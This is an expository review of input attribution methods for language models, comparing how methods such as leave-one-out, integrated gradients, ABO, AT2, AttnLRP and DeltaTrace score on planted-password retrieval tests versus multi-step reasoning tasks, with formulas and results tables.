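# Do input attribution methods validated on retrieval also work on complex reasoning?

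## How input attribution works and how it is scored

Input attribution methods explain a model's output by scoring the parts of its input. For a language model, the input is the prompt, and each score estimates how much one token (a word or piece of a word), sentence or example contributed to the output. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, where the scores form a heat map over the pixels, and later adapted them to text. People use them to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, check whether a decision depended on someone's gender, or confirm that a summary used the right page of a long file.

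Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody normally knows the right scores. Testers can get around this by hiding a password in thousands of words of unrelated text, asking the model for it, and checking whether the sentence with the password gets the highest scores. In a reasoning problem, no sentence contains the answer, and the model may write a page of working before reaching it. Whether a method that passes the password test can be trusted to show which premises the model used in such a problem depends partly on how the method computes its scores and partly on what the test counted as success.

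### Targets, units and scores

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form in which a method takes the tokens of a prompt, $X = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$, and an output $y$, and assigns each token a score $S(x_i)$ for how strongly it contributes to the output. The output is usually one token of the answer, and the scores describe contributions to the probability $q(y \mid X)$ that the model assigns to it. Some methods instead use the logarithm of that probability or the logit, the raw number the model computes before converting to probabilities.

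A contrastive attribution explains why a model wrote one token instead of another, such as "3" instead of "5", by scoring each input token by its effect on the gap between the two probabilities. Most methods explain one output token at a time, so longer answers need an extra step. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, ran the older methods once for each token of the answer and averaged the results.

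Attribution can also score units larger than a token. Ye and colleagues added up the scores of the tokens in each worked example to find which example in a prompt mattered. To save time on long prompts, Pan and colleagues removed a whole sentence at once and gave every token in it the same score.

### The main families of methods

Inside the model, each token is a vector of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of $q(y \mid X)$ with respect to an embedding is the rate at which the probability changes as that vector moves slightly. The simplest method, gradient norm, takes the size of the gradient as the score:

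$$S_{\text{GN}}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} q(y \mid X) \rVert_1$$

Input times gradient takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself, so the size and direction of the embedding also count:

$$S_{\text{I×G}}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} q(y \mid X) \cdot x_i$$

A gradient can be close to zero even for a token that matters, because the probability has levelled off near the actual prompt. Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a baseline input $X'$, often all zeros, and accumulating gradients along the straight line from there to the prompt:

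$$S_{\text{IG}}(x_i) = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\, q\big(y \mid X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output on the prompt and on the baseline, a property called completeness. The researcher chooses the baseline, and the choice affects the result. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues got consistently better attributions from zero vectors than from padding tokens. They also suspect that when prompts are long, inputs partway between the baseline and the prompt may no longer pose the same task, in which case the gradients at those points would relate to a different task.

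Gradient methods are still under development. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes its next-token probabilities. The Jacobian $J_t$ describes how that vector responds to small changes in token $t$, and the score is the part of the response along a chosen direction $v$:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf{T}} J_t \rVert_2$$

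Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the direction that makes one target word more likely. Fisher Scope uses the direction along which the whole predicted distribution changes most, and Temperature Scope uses the direction that controls how sharply peaked the distribution is. To evaluate them, Liu and colleagues removed the top-scored 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and measured the change in the correct word's log-probability, where a more negative score is better. When LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted the last word of a passage, Fisher and Temperature Scope both scored −1.32, slightly better than input times gradient at −1.28. Integrated gradients scored −1.10 and random removal scored −0.26. The other test was translation, so they did not test the scopes on planted passwords or chains of premises.

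Leave-one-out dispenses with gradients. It removes a part, runs the model again and records the fall in probability:

$$S_{\text{LOO}}(x_i) = q(y \mid X) - q(y \mid X_{\neg i})$$

Studies remove parts of the input in different ways. Ye and colleagues blocked the model's attention to a token in every layer, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. Pan and colleagues masked whole sentences, which typically cut the running time by a factor of 20 to 50.

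The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also measures the effect of a part's presence, but averages it over every combination of the other parts. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution give the formula, where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

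With two parts the sum is short. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, used it to divide credit between an image and the text that accompanied it. If $D_A$ is the fall in log-probability from masking part $A$ alone, and $D_{AB}$ the fall from masking both, then $A$ receives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_A + D_{AB} - D_B\big)$$

For an input with two parts, $A$ and $B$, the Shapley value of $A$ is the average of the effect of masking $A$ when $B$ is present and the effect when $B$ is already masked. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so computing exact values for twenty sentences would take more than a million runs. In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

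Learned linear surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, mask random selections of tokens and record the output each time. They then fit a weighted linear regression to predict the output based on which tokens were present. Each token's coefficient is its attribution score.

Attention-based scores come from the model's attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others in a given layer. Weights from a single layer are a poor guide because information from different tokens mixes as it moves through the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers. Attention flow treats them as capacities in a network and finds the maximum flow from each token to the output. Information flow routes scores each connection by how much the receiving vector would shrink without that contribution.

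Relevance propagation distributes the model's output value backwards through the layers to the input tokens, using fixed rules that keep the total constant. AttnLRP is a version with rules suited to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

| Method | Work for one target token | Form of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, input times gradient, Jacobian Scopes | One forward and one backward pass | First-order: based on the slope at the actual prompt |
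| Integrated gradients | One gradient for each step along the path | Additive: scores sum to the change from the baseline |
| Leave-one-out | One extra run per part | Real removals, one part at a time; no fixed sum |
| Shapley value | Up to 2ⁿ runs for n parts, fewer with sampling | Additive: scores sum to the joint effect |
| Linear surrogate | Many randomly masked runs | Additive: the fitted model is a weighted sum |
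| Attention rollout | One forward pass | Assumes that tokens mix linearly |
| Relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass | Additive: total relevance stays constant |

A first-order score is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a premise is not a small change. Additive scores can sum to exactly the right total and still be hard to interpret individually, since two premises may have no effect separately but determine the answer together. Bau Lab warns that linear methods will underestimate the importance of such tokens. This problem doesn't arise when the task is to retrieve a planted password, because the answer depends on only one sentence.

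### Retrieval, reasoning and faithfulness

A retrieval task is one whose answer stands in one place in the prompt, so that the model only has to find it and repeat it. Ye and colleagues include a very small one:

> a → 6, g → 3, w → 5, g → ?

The answer is 3, and only the second item supplies it. A reasoning task requires the model to derive the answer from several parts of the prompt. Another of their prompts looks much the same:

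> aa → aaaa, hh → hhhh, vvv → vvvvv, i → ?

The rules "add two letters" and "double the letters" both fit the first two items. The third item rules out doubling, so the answer is iii. No item contains that answer, and the third item identifies the rule only when compared with one of the others.

An attribution is plausible if it marks the parts of the input that a sensible person would call important, and faithful if it marks the parts that actually affect the model's output. On the retrieval prompt, almost any reader would mark the same item as important, and the model very probably depends on that item too. On the reasoning prompt, the model may depend on different parts of the input than a reader would mark, so a plausible attribution may not be faithful.

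In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue that comparing a heat map with human annotation measures how well the explanation imitates people, which is separate from whether it correctly reports what the model used. For example, a classifier might recognise a car in a photograph partly from the road it is on. A method that correctly highlights the road would then score worse when its heat map is compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

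Something similar happened in Ye and colleagues' experiments. One of their tasks had two candidate rules, "copy the letter in a given position" and "copy the odd letter out", and a single example in each prompt showed which was correct. That example is the plausible choice for the input that mattered, and the answer key marks it as such. But when Ye and colleagues removed it, Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer 98.0% of the time on prompts where the position rule was correct, and only 0.5% of the time where the odd-one-out rule was. The model defaulted to the position rule, which was correct on about half the prompts. Leave-one-out ranked the decisive example first in 56.0% of cases, which Ye and colleagues treat as a limitation of the method. One could equally say that if removing an example doesn't change the answer, a low score for that example is faithful, and the answer key was wrong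 for those prompts.

### Scores that use an answer key

When the tester knows which parts of the prompt the output depends on, an attribution method can be scored by counting how often it ranks those parts highly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the key example gets the highest score, and top-2 accuracy is the share on which it gets one of the two highest. Ye and colleagues report both because the model has to compare the key example with at least one other, and any of the others would do, so a method that ranks the key example second may still be correct. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing gives 10% on top-1 and 20% on top-2.

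Recovery rate does the same job for tokens. Pan and colleagues rank the prompt tokens by score, leave out anything the model generated, and keep the top tenth. If $T$ is that top tenth and $G$ is the set of tokens known to be relevant, then

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If a 1,000-token prompt contains a 20-token password sentence, a method that ranks 15 of those 20 tokens in its top 100 has a recovery rate of 0.75, while a random ordering would average 0.10. The measure counts only which tokens are in the top 100, regardless of how much attribution each one gets.

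### Deletion scores

Most real problems have no known correct attribution to compare against, so a deletion score tests the attribution against the model's behavior. Petsiuk and colleagues devised the procedure for images. It removes pixels in order, highest score first, and plots the probability of the model's original answer against the fraction removed. If the scores are faithful, the first removals take away what the model relied on, so the probability drops early. This makes the area under the curve small, so a lower deletion score is better. An insertion test restores the highest-scored parts first, and a larger area is better.

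Later papers, including that of Pan and colleagues, call the score RISE, after the title of the paper in which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the test. In that paper, RISE is an attribution method that measures a pixel's importance as the model's average output over many random masks that leave the pixel visible.

For text, Pan and colleagues replace tokens with a neutral one such as padding, 5% of the prompt at a time, and track the probability of everything the model generated, reasoning included. If $p_k$ is that probability after step $k$ of $N$, then

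$$\text{RISE}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

In an invented example, a prompt has five sentences, one of which matters a great deal, and the starting probability is 1. If a method ranks the important sentence first, the probability might be 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the sentences are removed in ranked order, an average of 0.08. If a method ranks it third, the values might be 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.40.

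RISE depends only on the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even though the attribution now gives weight to parts that had none. Their measure, magnitude aligned scoring or MAS, adds a penalty. At each step it compares the model's remaining probability, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, with $r_k$, the share of the total attribution that belongs to parts not yet removed:

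$$\text{MAS}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} p_k + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} |p_k - r_k|$$

Two methods that rank the five sentences identically both get 0.08 on RISE. If one of them divides its attribution as 80, 10, 5, 5 and 0%, the remaining shares are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0. These almost match the probabilities, and MAS comes to 0.09. If the other divides it as 24, 22, 20, 18 and 16%, the attribution drains away much more slowly than the probability, and MAS comes to 0.36. (Walker and colleagues also clip and rescale the final curve, which this example leaves out.)

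Later papers do not all define the MAS penalty the same way, so it is worth checking before implementing the score from one of them. Walker and colleagues use the share remaining, but the formula in Pan and colleagues' appendix uses the share already removed, which would penalise a well-aligned attribution. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a newer variant of integrated gradients, keeps the original definition. Both scores remain in use; Yuan and colleagues apply them to models that reason about images.

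### Two senses of transfer

A result on retrieval can carry over to reasoning in level or in ranking. The level transfers if a method that scores well on retrieval also scores well on reasoning. The ranking transfers if the methods that outperform others on retrieval also do so on reasoning, even if the scores change. An auditor with one method and an important decision to make needs the level to transfer, but a researcher choosing among several methods can rely on the ranking, at least at first.

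Pan and colleagues report figures that separate the two. They used RULER, a benchmark of synthetic long-context tasks, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and scored only answers that the model Qwen-3 8B got right. In the retrieval tasks the model had to find two, four or eight planted numbers. The reasoning task, variable tracking, had chains of assignments such as X2 = X1 scattered through the text, and the model had to follow one. These are the recovery rates for three of the methods:

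| Method | 2 planted numbers | 4 planted numbers | 8 planted numbers | Variable tracking (3 chains, 2 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.391 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Information flow routes | 0.471 | 0.328 | 0.012 | 0.136 |
| AttnLRP | 0.215 | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.212 |

AttnLRP scores about the same on variable tracking as on the retrieval test with two planted numbers, though its score is not high on either. Leave-one-out falls from 0.391 to 0.060, which is below the average for a random ordering. It scores well above AttnLRP on the retrieval test but well below it on variable tracking, so choosing between the two based on retrieval would lead to the wrong choice for variable tracking. The ranking of information flow routes and leave-one-out does transfer, because information flow routes scores higher on both tasks, but both methods lose most of their score.

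On pure retrieval with eight planted numbers, the three methods already rank in the same order as on variable tracking. Having several relevant places in the prompt may therefore be enough to change the ranking, even without reasoning. A fair test of transfer would have to hold the number of relevant places constant.

The ranking of methods can also change with the score. On the same variable-tracking prompts, information flow routes does worse than AttnLRP on recovery rate but clearly better on RISE deletion, where it scores 0.161 against 0.319 (lower is better). It has the best deletion score of the three methods both on variable tracking and on two planted numbers.

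Some of the ranking did hold in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the gradient methods on the retrieval task and all five reasoning tasks, and plain gradient norm tended to beat the more elaborate methods that followed it. Leave-one-out was generally the best method, although it ranked near the bottom on variable tracking. The task design probably explains much of this. Each prompt contained one example whose removal was meant to make the problem unsolvable, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this favours a method that removes one thing at a time.

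## What a retrieval test establishes

The hidden-password test is a kind of haystack test. Haystack tests originally measured how well models retrieve information from long prompts, and *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) credits the original version to Kamradt in 2023. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to attribution.

### The prompt and the Hit Ratio

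Each prompt has four parts:

| Part | Content in the published example | Should it get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer briefly | Yes |
| Irrelevant text | An essay about taking earplugs to an island off Maine | No |
| Secret message | The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin" | Yes |
| Query | A question asking for that password | Yes |

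Zhang and colleagues surround the message with irrelevant text of varying length and average the results over message positions between 10% and 90% of the way through.

They use made-up words so that the model cannot have learned the password in training. "Yin" is an ordinary word and a single token, but training text is unlikely to link it with Hagazin. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* goes further and uses random strings as the message, because models released after 2023 may have been trained on the original test.

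Before scoring anything, Zhang and colleagues check that the model gives the right password. Without this check, a low score for the message might only mean that the model hadn't used it. They then run the attribution method on the output token "Yin", scale the scores so that they sum to one, and compute the Hit Ratio:

$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt} + \text{score of secret message} + \text{score of query}}{\text{total score}}$$

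A perfect method would score 1, because it would assign no credit to the irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues chose pure retrieval because it requires no inference, so they know in advance which parts of the prompt deserve credit. This is harder to determine for reasoning problems, since a conclusion may need two premises together or follow from either one alone.

Even in a retrieval test, the answer key is right only if the irrelevant text doesn't affect the output. The essay about earplugs has no bearing on the question, but it may still lower the probability the model gives the password. If it does, a method with signed scores would be right to give some of it negative credit. Testers could check this by deleting the essay and seeing whether the probability of "Yin" changes.

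### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues also propose a new method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), which came out of an experiment with conflicting messages. They put three different passwords for Hagazin, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in one prompt and found that models consistently favoured the first. They then tried to change the model's answer by intervening in its attention.

When position $i$ in a transformer draws on position $j$, the model first computes a raw attention score, or attention logit, from a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ of dimension $d_k$:

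$$L_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function then turns the logits for position $i$ into attention weights that sum to one. Zhang and colleagues added a positive number to the logits of the tokens in the second message, so the model attended to that message more. As they increased the number, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

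ABO starts from the output and searches for the biases that would make it more likely:

1. Give each prompt token $j$ a single number $\alpha_j$, its bias, with a random starting value.
2. Add $\alpha_j$ to the logit of token $j$ wherever the model attends to it. Every layer uses the same bias, and so does every attention head (the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights).
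3. Run the model and compute the loss given below.
4. Adjust all the biases slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat for up to 50 to 200 steps, depending on the length of the prompt. Stop early if the probability of the output settles.
5. Read each token's final bias as its attribution score.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid X, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

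The first term falls as the output $y$ becomes more probable under the biased attention. In the second term, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and the sum of these values penalises high biases. The weight $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. A token should therefore get a high bias only if attending to it more raises the probability of the output enough to outweigh the penalty.

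Zhang and colleagues use the bias alone as the score and leave out the model's original attention, which partly reflects position and sentence structure. They also tried a separate bias for each head and layer, but this made the optimisation unstable without improving the attributions.

A high bias means extra attention to a token would make the output more likely, which isn't quite the same as the model having used the token. The password may get a low bias if the model already attends to it as much as is useful. A word the model overlooked could get a high bias because attending to it would have helped.

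The loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the biases. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting the same amount from every bias reduces the penalty without changing the prediction. How low the biases end up therefore depends on their starting values and on when the optimisation stops. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, but it can change the Hit Ratio, because a share of the total depends on how far the lowest scores are from zero.

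Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so ABO needs up to 200 times as much computation as gradient norm for one output token. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ABO is computationally demanding and that its optimisation makes results vary between runs and examples.

### Results at different lengths

The comparison includes gradient norm, input times gradient and four newer methods. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of tokens. AtMan perturbs the attention a token receives and measures the effect on the output. Token distribution dynamics (TDD) projects the model's internal vectors onto its vocabulary to see how each token shifts the prediction.

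The fourth is AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Only some attention heads attend to words that matter for the answer, so AT2 learns one coefficient for each head. In training, it masks random parts of the input, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and fits the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicts how masking changes the probability of the response. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

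These are the Hit Ratios, in percent, for two of the three models Zhang and colleagues tested. Uniform scoring gives every token the same score.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1K tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4K tokens | Mistral-7B, 1K tokens | Mistral-7B, 10K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
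| TDD | 15.57 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 |
| Input times gradient | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Uniform scoring | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |

ABO has the highest Hit Ratio in every column. On the third model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ABO's Hit Ratio fell from 38.89% at 1K tokens to 15.44% at 10K, while AT2's fell from 21.76% to 4.99%. ABO also led when the password was several tokens long, scoring 14.49% on LLaMA-2-7B at 4K tokens, compared with 4.41% for AT2.

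Still, ABO gave more than half of its total score to irrelevant text in every setting, and about 85% at 10K tokens, where the older methods gave it more than 94%. In a heat map from AT2, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of". *TracLLM* (2025) reports that existing methods such as Shapley values perform poorly on long prompts or require too much computation. Zhang and colleagues average over three runs and give no error bars, so small differences between the older methods may be due to chance.

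### Why the Hit Ratio falls with length

A method that assigned zero attribution to irrelevant tokens would keep a Hit Ratio of 100% at any prompt length. Most methods assign some attribution to every token, and a longer prompt has more irrelevant tokens adding to the total. The Hit Ratio can therefore fall even when the method separates relevant from irrelevant tokens as well as before.

We can correct for this using the uniform scores, because they equal the relevant tokens' share of the prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, that share was 7.50% of 1,000 tokens and 1.88% of 4,000 tokens, which is about 75 tokens in both cases. Only the irrelevant part of the prompt grew, from about 925 tokens to 3,925.

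Let $H$ be the Hit Ratio, $n$ the uniform share and $N$ the number of tokens in the prompt. The relevant tokens number $nN$ and divide $H$ between them, so their mean score is $H/(nN)$. The irrelevant tokens have a mean score of $(1-H)/((1-n)N)$. Dividing the first by the second shows how many times higher the average relevant token scores:

$$\frac{\text{mean relevant score}}{\text{mean irrelevant score}} = \frac{H}{1-H} \times \frac{1-n}{n}$$

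For ABO on LLaMA-2-7B at 1K tokens, this is 0.4175/0.5825 × 0.925/0.075, or about 8.8. The values below are arithmetic on the published Hit Ratios, not results that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1K tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4K tokens | Mistral-7B, 1K tokens | Mistral-7B, 10K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | 8.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 25.2 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| AtMan | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
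| TokenSHAP | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Input times gradient | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gradient norm | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, ABO and AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens slightly better at 4K than at 1K, although their Hit Ratios fell by more than half. If AT2's ratio had stayed at 3.3, its Hit Ratio at 4K would have been about 6.0%, close to the 6.62% that Zhang and colleagues measured, so the extra irrelevant tokens are enough to explain the whole fall. The two gradient methods got worse at this separation, and under input times gradient the average irrelevant token scored higher at 4K than the average relevant one. On both Mistral-7B and the distilled Qwen model, the ratio rose for every method between 1K and 10K tokens.

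Zhang and colleagues describe the falling Hit Ratios as a collapse in accuracy. This is fair for someone who adds up scores, for example to report what percentage of an answer came from one document, because thousands of tiny errors then outweigh the correct part. But someone who only looks at the highest-scored tokens mostly needs the relevant ones to stand out, and by that standard several methods did as well as before or improved. That comparison uses averages, though, so a few commas or common words in the irrelevant text could still outrank the password.

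Recovery rate is the share of relevant tokens ranked in the top tenth of the prompt's tokens, so a random ordering gets 10% whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The Hit Ratio of a random ordering, however, falls as the prompt grows. Raw Hit Ratios are therefore not comparable across prompt lengths or across tasks with different amounts of relevant text.

### What the Hit Ratio leaves out

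The Hit Ratio adds together the scores for the system prompt, the message and the query, so it doesn't show how a method divides credit among them. In the published example, 17 of the 75 relevant tokens are in the message and 19 are in the query. About half are in the system prompt, which doesn't mention the password. A method would get a perfect Hit Ratio whether it gave its whole score to "Yin" or to the first word of the system prompt.

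Zhang and colleagues move only the message, so the system prompt always comes first and the query always comes last. They blame some of the errors on positional bias, but their test counts a bias towards either end of the prompt as correct. Reporting the message's share separately would fix this. An auditor would also want this figure when checking whether an answer came from a particular document.

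The Hit Ratio also doesn't show which words inside the message receive the credit. "Yin" is the answer, but "Hagazin" connects it to the question. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this connection matters more. A passage names both a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the question asks about the author of the play. The names supply the candidate answers and the phrase "the author of the play" selects one, so a good attribution has to account for both the names and the phrase. Much of the difficulty in a reasoning problem with several premises lies in connections like this.

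Input times gradient and Shapley values can both give negative scores, so a share of the total depends on whether the tester drops those scores or takes their absolute values. Zhang and colleagues state only that they scale each method's scores to sum to one.

A method can have a low Hit Ratio and still do what it was designed to do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2 to predict the effect of removing text. To evaluate it, they removed random sets of tokens or sentences, summed the scores of the remaining text, and checked whether these sums ranked the sets in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. AT2 did about as well on this test as methods that make many removals for every prompt. Its low Hit Ratio is compatible with that result because the two measures test different properties of the scores.

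Other tests use a narrower answer key. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) joins two segments of text. An attribution method scores higher for assigning credit to marked evidence in the second segment and lower for assigning credit to the first. This separates the evidence from its surroundings better than the Hit Ratio does. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the tokens they judge necessary for a correct answer, and these may not be the tokens the tested model used.

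A method could also pass by giving high scores to any out-of-place sentence, without tracking what the model used. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) points out that the target in a haystack test stands out because it is clearly irrelevant to the surrounding text. Planting a second odd sentence, unrelated to the question, would expose a method that relies on this. Zhang and colleagues used similar prompts, with three conflicting passwords, to develop ABO, but didn't score the other methods on them.

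### Pruning multi-hop questions

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly covers retrieval-style prompts, and suggest extending it to multi-step reasoning. They also ran an experiment outside retrieval, in which they took the words that each method scored as most responsible for a toxic output and replaced them with spaces. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. This shows that the top-scored words mattered, but the task doesn't involve combining facts.

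Their pruning experiment comes closer to reasoning. It uses 2WikiMQA, a set of multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. An invented example would be a question about where the director of a certain film was born, with the director's name in one article and the birthplace in another. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scored tokens from each prompt and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B, in percent:

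| Method | 10% pruned | 50% pruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 97% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Input times gradient | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Uniform scoring | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

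When half the prompt is removed, the methods perform about equally, presumably because so much of the prompt is irrelevant. But when only the 5% of tokens that each method ranks highest remain, the model answers 51.2% of questions correctly with ABO and 36.2% with AT2. ABO also leads at 5% on the other two models, Qwen3-8B (40.3% against 30.0%) and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small (47.0% against 32.5%).

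ABO, AT2 and AtMan took the top three places here, in the same order as on short haystack prompts, which is some evidence that the ranking of methods transfers. But TDD, which usually beat both gradient methods on the haystack test, came below them on all three models at 90% and 95% pruning. The gaps between the lowest-ranked methods are small, and the haystack test used different models.

Pruning has two weaknesses as a test of attribution for reasoning. It shows whether the remaining tokens are enough to answer the question, but not whether the model relied on them when it had the whole prompt. Also, if only one birthplace remains after pruning, a model could answer from the article about the director alone, and accuracy would be the same whether or not the method had identified the first fact.

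The methods may have done well for reasons besides finding the facts. Uniform scoring doesn't rank tokens, so pruning by it is presumably random, and removing 10% of tokens this way already left accuracy 19 to 23 points below the other methods. Deleting single tokens makes text hard to read, so a method may do well partly by leaving phrases intact. Zhang and colleagues call the task multiple choice, yet random pruning brought accuracy down to 0%, below what guessing should give, possibly because it also removed parts of the question or the answer options. If so, a method would score higher simply by keeping those parts.

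Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided the readability problem by pruning whole passages. They used HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages and most of the others are distractors. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest gave better answers than the full prompt, averaged over 4,000 questions. It also beat pruning by average attention or by a linear surrogate fitted to 32 masked runs. So AT2's scores were useful on questions that combine two facts, at least for choosing passages.

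### Repairing errors in arithmetic problems

The other experiment on reasoning uses GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. In one problem, 20% of a dance class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the word "remaining", so it calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. When Zhang and colleagues added a positive attention bias to "remaining", the model calculated 25% of the 16 students left and gave the correct answer, 60%.

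Zhang and colleagues repeated this on 50 problems that the model had got wrong by misreading or overlooking part of the text, and the bias corrected 45 of them. But they chose the words to bias by hand instead of using ABO to find them, so the experiment tests whether attention can steer a model's reasoning and provides no evidence about attribution. They also don't report what happens when a randomly chosen word is biased, so it is unclear how many of the 45 corrections depended on picking the right word.

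At least one of the published examples is doubtful. In the question as printed, one quarter of the jelly beans in a jar are coconut-flavoured, and the task is to find the total if 750 have that flavour. That gives 3,000, but Zhang and colleagues count 3,000 as the error and give 4,000 as the corrected answer. The printed question may contain a mistake.

The dance problem also shows that the words that would help a model can differ from the words it used. Running ABO on the correct answer would probably give "remaining" a high bias, since extra attention to it makes that answer more likely. But the model had overlooked the word when it wrote 55%. To learn why the model went wrong, an auditor needs the attribution for 55%, and Zhang and colleagues do not test whether ABO gets that right.

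### The same methods on retrieval and reasoning

Liang and colleagues tested several methods on both retrieval and reasoning tasks with the same model, Qwen3-8B, so their results are more direct evidence about transfer. Their own method, DeltaTrace, measures how much the log-probability of the response changes when all the context tokens under study are masked together, and divides that change among the tokens. A token gets a positive score if it supports the response and a negative score if it opposes it.

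For retrieval they used haystack prompts from RULER and counted how many of the relevant tokens appeared in the top 10%. They counted only the planted sentences as relevant, so a method gained nothing from crediting the instructions or the question. For HotpotQA they used a stricter measure: a question counts as a success only if every official supporting fact falls within the top 30% of the text. All values are percentages:

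| Method | Retrieval, 2 planted numbers | Variable tracking, 3 chains, 2 steps | HotpotQA, all facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 67.24 | 93.81 | 85.42 |
| Information flow routes | 47.10 | 81.16 | 85.42 |
| Leave-one-out | 39.05 | 26.69 | 35.42 |
| AttnLRP | 21.49 | 83.37 | 87.50 |

AttnLRP ranked last of these four methods on retrieval, second on variable tracking and first on HotpotQA. It beat the second-place method by only one of the 48 HotpotQA questions, but it beat leave-one-out by 25. Someone who rejected AttnLRP because of its retrieval score would have rejected one of the better methods for finding the facts behind a multi-hop answer. DeltaTrace did well on all three tasks.

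However, AttnLRP had the worst deletion score (RISE) on HotpotQA of the seven methods Liang and colleagues compared, at 0.155, while DeltaTrace had the best, at 0.028. AttnLRP often found the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary, but removing the tokens it scored highest lowered the probability of the model's response relatively slowly.

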